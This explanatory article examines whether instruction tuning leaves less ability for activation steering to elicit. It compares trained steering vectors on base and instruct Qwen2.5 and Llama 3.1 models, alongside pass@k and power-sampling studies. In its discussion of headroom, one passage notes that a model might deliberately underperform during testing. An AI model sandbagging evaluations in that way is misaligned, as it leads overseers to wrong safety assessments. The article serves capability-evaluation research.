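# Does instruction tuning leave less for activation steering to elicit?

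## Base models, tuned models and activation steering

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Much of the work on steering aims at tone, topic or personality. Evaluators, who test what models are capable of, also use it because a vector may bring out ability that a model has but doesn't normally show. Developers already train their models heavily to make that ability usable, so it isn't obvious how much a vector can still bring out after that training.

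Take Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It comes as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruct version, the same network after further training in answering requests. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors for both versions by the same method and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The base model's average score rose from 12.0% to 36.4%. The instruct version went from 35.8% to 38.9%. (The base model's starting score is noisy, with a spread of about 6 points between runs, but that is small next to a gain of 24.)

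So steering brought the base model roughly to where the tuned model had started, and the tuned model gained only 3 points. Instruction tuning may already have elicited most of what the vectors could in this pair of models. This isn't a general rule, though, because when the same researchers repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the instruct version gained more than the base model.

### What each stage of training does

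A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of those steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the weights until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of mathematics and code, because these help to predict text, but it has no particular tendency to answer requests. If asked for a soup recipe, it may continue with a second request, as if the page were a list of forum posts.

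Post-training is everything after that. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token.

Preference training takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate model to human rankings and use its scores as a reward. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization uses neither the separate model nor the reinforcement learning loop.

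In distillation, a stronger model writes the responses and a weaker one trains on them. Mechanically, this can look just like instruction tuning, but the text differs because a stronger model's worked solution may contain steps that the weaker one would almost never have produced.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, making successful attempts more likely. In the widely used variant that *WildTrace* (2026) describes, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training credits each answer according to how its reward compares with the others' in the group.

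*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by their effect on behaviour. Training can make useful behaviour reachable that the model would hardly ever have shown, or it can shift probability among things the model already does. Training on text from outside the model can have either effect. Learning from the model's own attempts mostly shifts probability, although strong guidance can also open up new reasoning paths. To work out what tuning leaves for steering to elicit, we need to know which effect the training had, and we can't tell that from the name of the training stage alone.

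Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days of post-training. The reasoning model went through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and improved at each step. The developers also ran reinforcement learning directly on a smaller base model, without instruction tuning it first. They deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training, so a modern "base model" may already have seen many instructions, which blurs any comparison between base and tuned models.

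### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of several dozen layers. At each token position the model carries a running vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

next h = h + attention output + feed-forward output

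Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current position, and the feed-forward part works on what is already there. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

Steering puts one more addition into this sequence, at a layer that the experimenter chooses:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so v carries through to the output, and every later layer computes on the shifted vector. The method assumes that models encode high-level properties as directions in this space, so that moving along a direction strengthens or weakens that property. A good deal of evidence supports this hypothesis.

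### Two ways to find the vector

The cheaper way is to compare averages. The experimenter collects N pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, records the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at one layer, and takes the mean difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

A contrastive vector here is the mean activation on problems the model solves minus the mean activation on problems it fails. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two problems the model solves give activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), whose mean is (4, 3). Two problems it fails give (1, 3) and (3, 5), whose mean is (2, 4). The contrastive vector is then v = (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1).

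Suppose a new problem gives h = (1, 4), and the later layers produce the right answer whenever the first number exceeds the second. Without steering, the answer is wrong because 1 is less than 4. With α = 1, the state is (3, 3), which is on the boundary. With α = 2, the state is (5, 2), and the answer is right.

But suppose the later layers depended only on the first number plus twice the second. Adding v changes that sum by 2 − 2 = 0, so steering would have no effect at any strength, even though v perfectly separates the solved problems from the failed ones. Laubrock (2026) makes the same point in *Represented but misread*: the effect of steering depends on the angle between the vector and the model's decision boundary. A contrastive vector may therefore fail because it points in the wrong direction.

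Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, applied the contrastive idea to reasoning, along with a close variant that takes the main direction of variation among the differences. Their positive examples were problems the model had solved. They tried both problems it had got wrong and strings of 75 random characters as negatives. They did not expect the method to help on tasks a model could not adequately do, since the vector comes from the model's own activations. For the small Pythia models, they reported results on only the easiest of their three tasks.

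The other way is to search for v directly, which gives a trained vector. In Sinii and colleagues' method, v starts at zero and every other weight stays frozen. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and the update changes v to make the right answers more likely. This repeats over thousands of problems.

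A trained vector is optimized directly for the score, so it is usually the stronger test of what a model can be pushed to do. But because this is a form of training, it might teach the model something new. The common view is that steering vectors amplify computations the model already has, and one of Sinii and colleagues' findings fits this well. They trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". When they removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, though that one word is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics.

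### Layer and strength

The layer where a steering vector is added determines how much later computation can act on it. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn. The model scored 14.3% without steering, about 40% with a middle-layer vector and 29.4% with the last-layer vector, while vectors at two late layers reached only about 21%. Using vectors at all layers together raised the score to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from training all the weights. Contrastive studies often use a middle layer, as Højer and colleagues did.

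Very strong steering makes the output depend less on the prompt. In the toy example, take two prompts with states (1, 4) and (4, 3), and steer both with α = 20. They become (41, −16) and (44, −17). Rescaling these to length 1, as the model in effect does before the output, gives (0.932, −0.364) and (0.933, −0.360), which are almost identical. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this happens in real transformers. As α grows without limit, the next-token scores depend only on v and no longer on the prompt. When they steered toward "joy" at very high strength, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.

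The text starts to degrade well before that point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the intended trait peaked at low to moderate steering strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some over-steered models repeated themselves and others lost coherence, with Qwen2.5 producing stray Chinese tokens.

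Even weak steering does some damage, though it can be slight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, in a simplified model, that the error in predicting ordinary text rises with α² near zero, and they saw the same U-shape in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only a couple of points. A model that gets worse on general text on average could still improve on one particular task, which is what an evaluator is looking for. In practice, experimenters try a range of strengths and keep the best. They need to choose it on questions outside the test, or luck will inflate the gain.

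### Demonstrated ability, latent ability and headroom

*Demonstrated ability* is the score that a model gets without steering under a stated prompt, template and sampling method. The definition includes these conditions because they can change the score a great deal. Unsteered Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 24.8% when it always picks the most likely token and 14.3% when it samples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 3.3% with one chat template (the fixed text around a request) and 11.8% with another. When a steering vector is tested against a poor starting configuration, part of its gain may come from making up for that configuration.

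*Latent ability* is the best score the model could reach by any elicitation that adds no new knowledge or skill. *Headroom* is the difference between latent ability and the model's score without steering. Nobody observes latent ability directly. A steering vector that raises the score gives a lower bound on it, but a vector that fails gives no upper bound. If the vectors in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment added no new knowledge or skill, the base model had at least 24 points of headroom and the instruct version at least 3.

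There is independent evidence that headroom exists. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, to tell true answers from false ones. On questions about common misconceptions, the classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Not all of that gap is headroom, since a classifier that guesses is right half the time. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether plain and negated statements were true. Classifiers could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until post-training. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, even though classifiers could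 again read the information from the activations. Tuning is usually meant to close such gaps, but it can evidently widen them too.

For an evaluator, headroom is the part of a model's ability that an ordinary test misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A malicious user might find those improvements after release. A model might also underperform specifically during testing, and the Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that this could lead to wrong safety assessments. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method.

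None of this concerns steering that only changes a model's topic or tone. Many steering studies use a second model to judge whether the text shows joy, malice or flattery, and a vector can pass that test without increasing the number of correct answers. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models toward "math", words such as "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" became likely. By contrast, the last-layer vector that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score mostly promoted the word "To".

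## The argument that tuning shrinks the gain, and what it assumes

If tuning has already brought out most of a model's ability, a steering vector has little left to find. This argument has four premises.

1. Steering can raise a score only by using headroom. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers added to a network with billions of weights, and those numbers seem unlikely to hold a new method for solving equations. The last-layer vector whose main effect was the word "To" fits this view.
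2. Post-training raises demonstrated ability. Developers do it for this purpose, and on the tasks they train for it usually works.
3. Post-training leaves latent ability about where it was. Pretraining uses far more text, so that is presumably where a model picks up most of its knowledge and skill.
4. Steering converts about the same fraction of headroom in a tuned model as in a base model. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so directions that mattered before should still matter afterwards.

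*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) provides some evidence that directions survive training. Gupta and Gupta studied what Qwen2.5-1.5B does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. They computed a contrastive vector between cases where the model followed the prompt and cases where it answered from memory, then used preference training to make it follow the prompt more often. The vector's direction hardly changed during training (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction). Subtracting the original vector from the trained model's activations removed most of the gain, and adding it to the checkpoint from before this training reproduced 35% of the gain. However, that checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests a later stage of post-training, not the step from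 base to instruct.

If all four premises hold, a tuned model must gain less from steering. Few people would dispute that post-training raises default scores. It is much less certain that latent ability stays the same, or that steering works equally well after tuning.

### How tuning changes the headroom

Write D for demonstrated ability, L for latent ability and e for steering efficiency. The gain from steering is then

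gain = e(L − D)

Suppose tuning raises D by a and L by b, and changes the efficiency from e to e′. The headroom becomes (L + b) − (D + a), or L − D − a + b. So tuning shrinks the gain only if

e′(L − D − a + b) < e(L − D)

The argument above assumes that b is zero and e′ equals e, in which case any positive a is enough to shrink the gain. Otherwise, the gain may or may not shrink.

Take an invented base model that scores 20 on some test and could reach 60. Steering captures half of its headroom and gains 20 points. Tuning then raises the unsteered score to 50, and the steering gain depends on what else tuning did:

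| Model | D | L | e | Gain | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Tuned, same latent ability | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 5 | 55 |
| Tuned, more latent ability | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 15 | 65 |
| Tuned, more latent ability, and steering works better | 50 | 80 | 0.8 | 24 | 74 |

In the last row, the tuned model gains more than the base model, despite starting 30 points higher. With a latent ability of 80, this happens whenever the efficiency exceeds two thirds, but with a latent ability of 60 it can't happen, because only 10 points of headroom remain.

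Tuning can also shrink the gain simply by raising scores close to the test's maximum. If a tuned model already scores 95% on an easy test, no method can add more than 5 points, whatever tuning did inside the model. A fair test needs questions that the tuned model still often gets wrong.

### Four patterns that tell the cases apart

An experimenter can't see L or e, only the scores with and without steering. But the steered score is

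D + e(L − D) = (1 − e)D + eL

so when steering is very efficient, it comes close to L wherever the model started. That gives four patterns to look for:

- The steered base model and the steered tuned model reach the same score. Tuning only elicited ability that was already there.
- The steered tuned model ends higher. Tuning added ability or made steering work better.
- The models start level and gain equally. Tuning did not touch the task.
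- The tuned model starts lower and gains more. Tuning suppressed the ability, and steering brings it back.

Inefficient steering can make it hard to tell whether tuning added ability or only elicited it. In the table, the base model and the tuned model have the same latent ability and could both reach 60, but they end at 40 and 55. That 15-point difference is (1 − e)a, the part of tuning's improvement that inefficient steering failed to match. A higher final score for the tuned model is therefore poor evidence of added ability unless the steering method is known to be efficient. Equal gains from unequal starting scores are also ambiguous, since tuning may have raised latent and demonstrated ability by the same amount.

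The Qwen2.5-7B models scored within 3 points of each other when steered, which fits the idea that tuning only elicited what the model could already do. Tuning may also suppress some of it, as Laubrock's results on AI-written German suggest.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that post-training mostly elicits abilities a model already has to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. The 2023 paper's superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that tuning teaches the model which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. In 2024 Lin and colleagues got base models to follow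 instructions without changing any weights, using a prompt that explained the task and gave a few examples. If a page of text can replace instruction tuning, the base model must already have had the ability to answer.

Critics soon pointed out that a model able to answer a question may not answer it as well as it could. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that scores kept improving as a power law. With suitable training, the models also became much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of alignment could be reproduced by retraining only a model's output layer. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it did not fully reproduce the effect of alignment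 on grade-school mathematics or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from vague terms. They propose measuring the length of the program needed to bring a given model up to a given score, counting any prompt, training data or added weights as part of the program. Base models need only very short programs. Without one, the three they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

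This is good evidence that base models have a lot of headroom, but it doesn't show that tuning leaves latent ability unchanged. For the small model SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score from any of their methods was 58.4% with the pretrained checkpoint and 82.8% with the post-trained one. Taken at face value, these scores put b at about 24 points. But the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, so the model may have improved on this kind of question without getting better at mathematics in general.

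### Giving the base model many attempts

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards allows a more direct test, because a program can grade thousands of answers. Researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with a chance p of success on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. It then has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training lifts the success rate to 90% on one problem and drops it to zero on the other, the average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. So training can make a model far more useful while shrinking the set of problems it can ever solve.

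*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families. In mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained directly with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

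*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. The paper also concludes that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

Distillation, by contrast, apparently does add something new from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model however many attempts they were given. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Steering base models recovered about 76% of the gap to reinforcement-trained models but only 11% of the gap to distilled ones. In the formula, b therefore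 depends on the kind of training and may be close to zero for one stage and large for another.

### What a falling pass@k can hide

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@256 is a net figure, combining gains on some problems with losses on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that reinforcement learning typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, so the model fails on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are among problems the base model solves too rarely for a correct answer to turn up reliably during training.

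Chen and colleagues followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Whether this counts as new ability is debatable. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably already within reach. When every attempt fails, training can only push the model away from its usual mistakes. Since no solution comes from outside, one could fairly call the result elicitation.

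Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In standard group-based training, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the average. They therefore had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on those solutions, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, some already tuned, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

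So a small amount of outside guidance can raise latent ability, at least as measured by pass@256. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task, sharpening what the base model can already do and possibly unlocking new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Developers of frontier models combine several kinds of training, so it is hard to assume that b is zero for the finished model.

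### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more probable, sampling differently should give much of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α and sampling from the result. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Nobody can list every possible answer, so their algorithm repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and tends to keep the more probable version. The method uses no training and no answer checker. Base models sampled this way nearly matched reinforcement-trained ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and beat them on some tasks outside the training domain, such as writing code. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes this as strong support for the view that the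 reasoning ability was largely latent in the base model.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran a faster version of power sampling on the base and instruct Qwen2.5-7B models. On MATH-500, the base model went from 39.0% to 70.6% and the instruct model from 73.1% to 76.9%. The argument predicts this smaller gain for the instruct model, though power sampling doesn't use a steering vector.

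However, about three quarters of the base model's gain came from lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model stick to its more likely tokens. This change alone raised the base model's score to 63.1%. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling adds 7.5 points to the base model and 1.5 to the instruct model. The tuned model still gains less, but the difference is far smaller. Much of what looks like hidden ability in a base model may therefore be the result of sampling at too high a temperature.

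Talwar and colleagues also report a result that goes against the assumption of equal efficiency. They fine-tuned models to imitate the sharpened distribution, again without using correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised the instruct model's score from 35.9% to 41.0%. The same fine-tuning made the base model collapse into very short answers, and its best score with any other method was 32.2%, up from 28.6%. The instruct model gained more here because only it could use the strongest method. The researchers' explanation is that the method needs a model that already tends to give answers of a sensible length, which instruction tuning provides.

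Power sampling is also much weaker on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They ran full power sampling on problems from two of the competition years, where it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three pairs of models.

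Then they had the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the AIME gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But rules that inserted "Wait" at set points, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, made the base model worse.

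The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, and with 256 attempts it solved about as many problems as the trained model (61.6% against 61.4%), but it chose poorly at a few points. One interpretation is that the base model had a large latent ability that sampling and simple rules are too inefficient to reach. Another is that choosing what to write at those points is itself a skill, which reinforcement learning taught. The experiment is consistent with both, but the value of b depends on which interpretation is used.

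### Why latent ability has only a lower bound

Measuring L exactly would require trying every prompt, vector and sampling method that adds no knowledge or skill. Nobody can do that, so the highest score any of them has reached is only a lower bound on L.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same difficulty with their shortest program. No general procedure can find it, so any working program gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

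Pass@k doesn't solve the problem. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. At realistic numbers, pass@k still counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, whereas a model in use has to give one answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH-500 with one attempt and 96.2% with 256. To reach 96.2% with one final answer per problem, it would need a checker that recognises the right answer among the 256 attempts, and the model may not have the knowledge to do this itself. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues note that a limited number of samples can't reveal everything a model can generate.

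Elicitation is also hard to separate from teaching. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits, about 15 times as much as the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is small compared with a model's weights, but large enough that a trained vector could have taught the model something.

If L is uncertain, so is e, because a steering experiment measures only their combined effect. A gain of 5 points could mean that steering captured half of a 10-point headroom or a tenth of a 50-point one. An evaluator would draw very different conclusions in the two cases, since 5 points would remain to be elicited in the first and 45 in the second.

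Trying a stronger method narrows the range. Talwar and colleagues' best method raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score on MATH-500 to 70.6%, so the model's headroom was at least 31.6 points. A simpler method, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest average token probability, gained 28.2 points. Its efficiency was therefore at most 0.89, and finding a better method would lower that limit.

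The tuned model's score is a lower bound on the base model's latent ability too, but only if instruction tuning added no ability of its own, which is the premise in dispute. If that premise holds, the 78.4% that the instruct model reached after Talwar and colleagues' fine-tuning would put the base model's headroom at 39 points or more.

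## Matched base and instruct models with trained vectors

The most direct test of the argument is to train vectors in the same way for a base model and its instruct version, then compare the gains. Sinii and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both Qwen pairs fit the argument. The Llama pair shows the opposite, but that result depends heavily on how the models were prompted and sampled.

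### How the experiment worked

For this comparison, Sinii and colleagues froze the model's weights, added a vector after every layer, and trained all the vectors together. Each layer's vector is the same for every prompt and token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so its vectors total 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's size.

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics. In the group's main runs, each update used 128 problems with 16 attempts at each.

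The researchers then tested each model on six benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier school competition), MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The models sampled at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six scores, so the 30 problems of one AIME count as much as the 500 in MATH-500.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Gain |
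|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.52 | 22.72 | 22.20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 13.44 | 23.82 | 10.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.04 | 36.44 | 24.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 35.82 | 38.89 | 3.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.91 | 9.18 | 8.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct, base model's template | 3.33 | 21.76 | 18.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct, chat template | 11.81 | 26.14 | 14.33 |

Each score averages three evaluation runs, which differ little except for the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B base model. The runs don't measure how much retraining the vectors from scratch would change the scores. This matters most for the smallest gain, 3 points for the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model.

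### The Qwen pairs

At 7 billion parameters, the match between the steered base model and the unsteered instruct model holds for each benchmark separately as well as for the average:

| Benchmark | Base | Base, steered | Instruct | Instruct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| MATH-500 | 30.0 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
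| Minerva Math | 7.1 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 41.7 |

The steered base model scores within 2 points of the unsteered instruct model on all six tests, including the harder ones. One would expect it to fall behind on at least those if instruction tuning had taught the model a lot of new mathematics.

The instruct model's small gain isn't a ceiling effect either, because the steered model still fails most AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model of the same size with further pretraining on mathematics, reaches 42.8% with its own vectors.

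The smaller pair supports the argument less clearly. Instruction tuning brought the 1.5B model only to 13.4%, and steering then added another 10 points. But the two steered models finish about 1 point apart, as expected if tuning elicited some of the model's existing ability and the vectors elicited the rest. On AMC 2023, the steered base model scored slightly higher than the steered instruct model, at 33.9% against 31.8%.

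### Llama and the chat template

Steering with a trained vector raises the Llama base model from 0.9% to 9.2% and the instruct model from 3.3% to 21.8%. The instruct model's gain in percentage points is more than twice the base model's.

The template is part of the explanation. The Llama base model was not trained with markers for chat turns, so Sinii and colleagues gave it a plain-text prompt describing a conversation in which the assistant first reasons and then answers. They gave the instruct model the same prompt to keep the comparison even, but Meta had tuned that model on chats with turn markers, and it did very badly without them. When the researchers switched it to a chat template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, its unsteered score rose by 8.5 points and its steered score by only 4.4.

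So about 4 points of the instruct model's original gain came from compensating for an unsuitable prompt. With the better prompt, it still gained 6 points more than the base model. On MATH-500, its lead disappeared with the chat template. It gained 23 points, compared with 48 with the plain-text prompt and 24 for the base model. Both models stayed at or near zero on AIME 2025. The instruct model kept its lead on the other four benchmarks, including AMC 2023, where it gained 23 points and the base model gained 8.

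Base and instruct models are hard to compare fairly. Using the same prompt for both handicaps the instruct model, and using the prompt that works best for each changes the prompt as well as the model. The base models' prompts also contained no worked examples, which are the usual way to get a base model to answer questions, so their unsteered scores are lower than a careful evaluator would get.

### Sampling against greedy decoding

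Sampling at temperature 1 also lowers the starting scores, because a long solution takes hundreds of tokens and one badly sampled token can ruin it. Greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the most likely token.

With the chat template, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 11.7% when sampling and 21.5% with greedy decoding. The steered model scores 25.8%, which is a gain of 14.1 points over the sampled score but only 4.3 over the greedy score. Switching the unsteered model from sampling to greedy decoding therefore produces about 70% of the apparent gain without any steering.

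The steered score might also rise under greedy decoding. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* gives identical steered figures for the two decoding methods, including the error margins, so the greedy figure may be a copy of the other. A version of the model with all its weights trained rose from 26.4% to 28.4% when decoding was switched to greedy. If the steered model improved by as much, its true gain under greedy decoding would be about 6 points.

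The same problem affects the base models. *Think small*, a conference poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, lists unsteered, steered and fully trained averages for seven models on the same six benchmarks. Its unsteered scores are probably from greedy decoding, because they closely match the greedy scores wherever both are available, though the poster doesn't specify the method. The Qwen2.5-7B base model starts at 24.2% on the poster, twice its sampled score, and rises to 36.4%, so it gains 12 points rather than 24.

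That is still much larger than the instruct model's 3 points, and greedy decoding would probably not increase the instruct model's gain. Talwar and colleagues found that a lower temperature improved the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model by only a couple of points on MATH-500, compared with 24 points for the base model.

For Llama, however, the reversal does not appear in the poster's results. The base model goes from 3.9% to 9.1%, a gain of 5.2 points, and the instruct model goes from 21.7% to 26.1%, a gain of 4.4 points. Given the doubt about the greedy steered scores, it is safest to treat the two gains as about equal.

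### The same Llama pair on easier problems

In an earlier paper, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, the group had already trained vectors for both Llama models, using GSM8K and the MATH competition problems. There the base model gained more every time:

| Test of the Llama 3.1 8B pair | Base gain | Instruct gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks, sampled, same template | 8.3 | 18.4 |
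| Six benchmarks, sampled, chat template for instruct | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Six benchmarks, poster's unsteered scores | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| MATH, vectors trained on MATH | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K, vectors trained on GSM8K | 69.3 | 21.2 |

The GSM8K row exaggerates the contrast, because the instruct model started at 66.0% and could not have gained more than 34 points. The MATH row is a fairer comparison, and its two gains are close.

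With one pair of models, the sign of the result depends on the prompt, the decoding method and the difficulty of the problems, so the Llama reversal is poor evidence that tuned models have more headroom in general.

The large difference between the two models' steered scores is much more robust. On the six benchmarks, the steered instruct model scores 22% to 26% and the steered base model about 9%, whatever the template. By contrast, the steered Qwen base and instruct models finish close together.

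### Why the Llama base model stays behind

One possible reason is that the base model was too weak to learn from its own attempts. If it had a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts would produce at least one correct answer on only about 15% of problems, and the other 85% would provide no signal for training the vectors. The base model might therefore have the ability even though training failed to elicit it.

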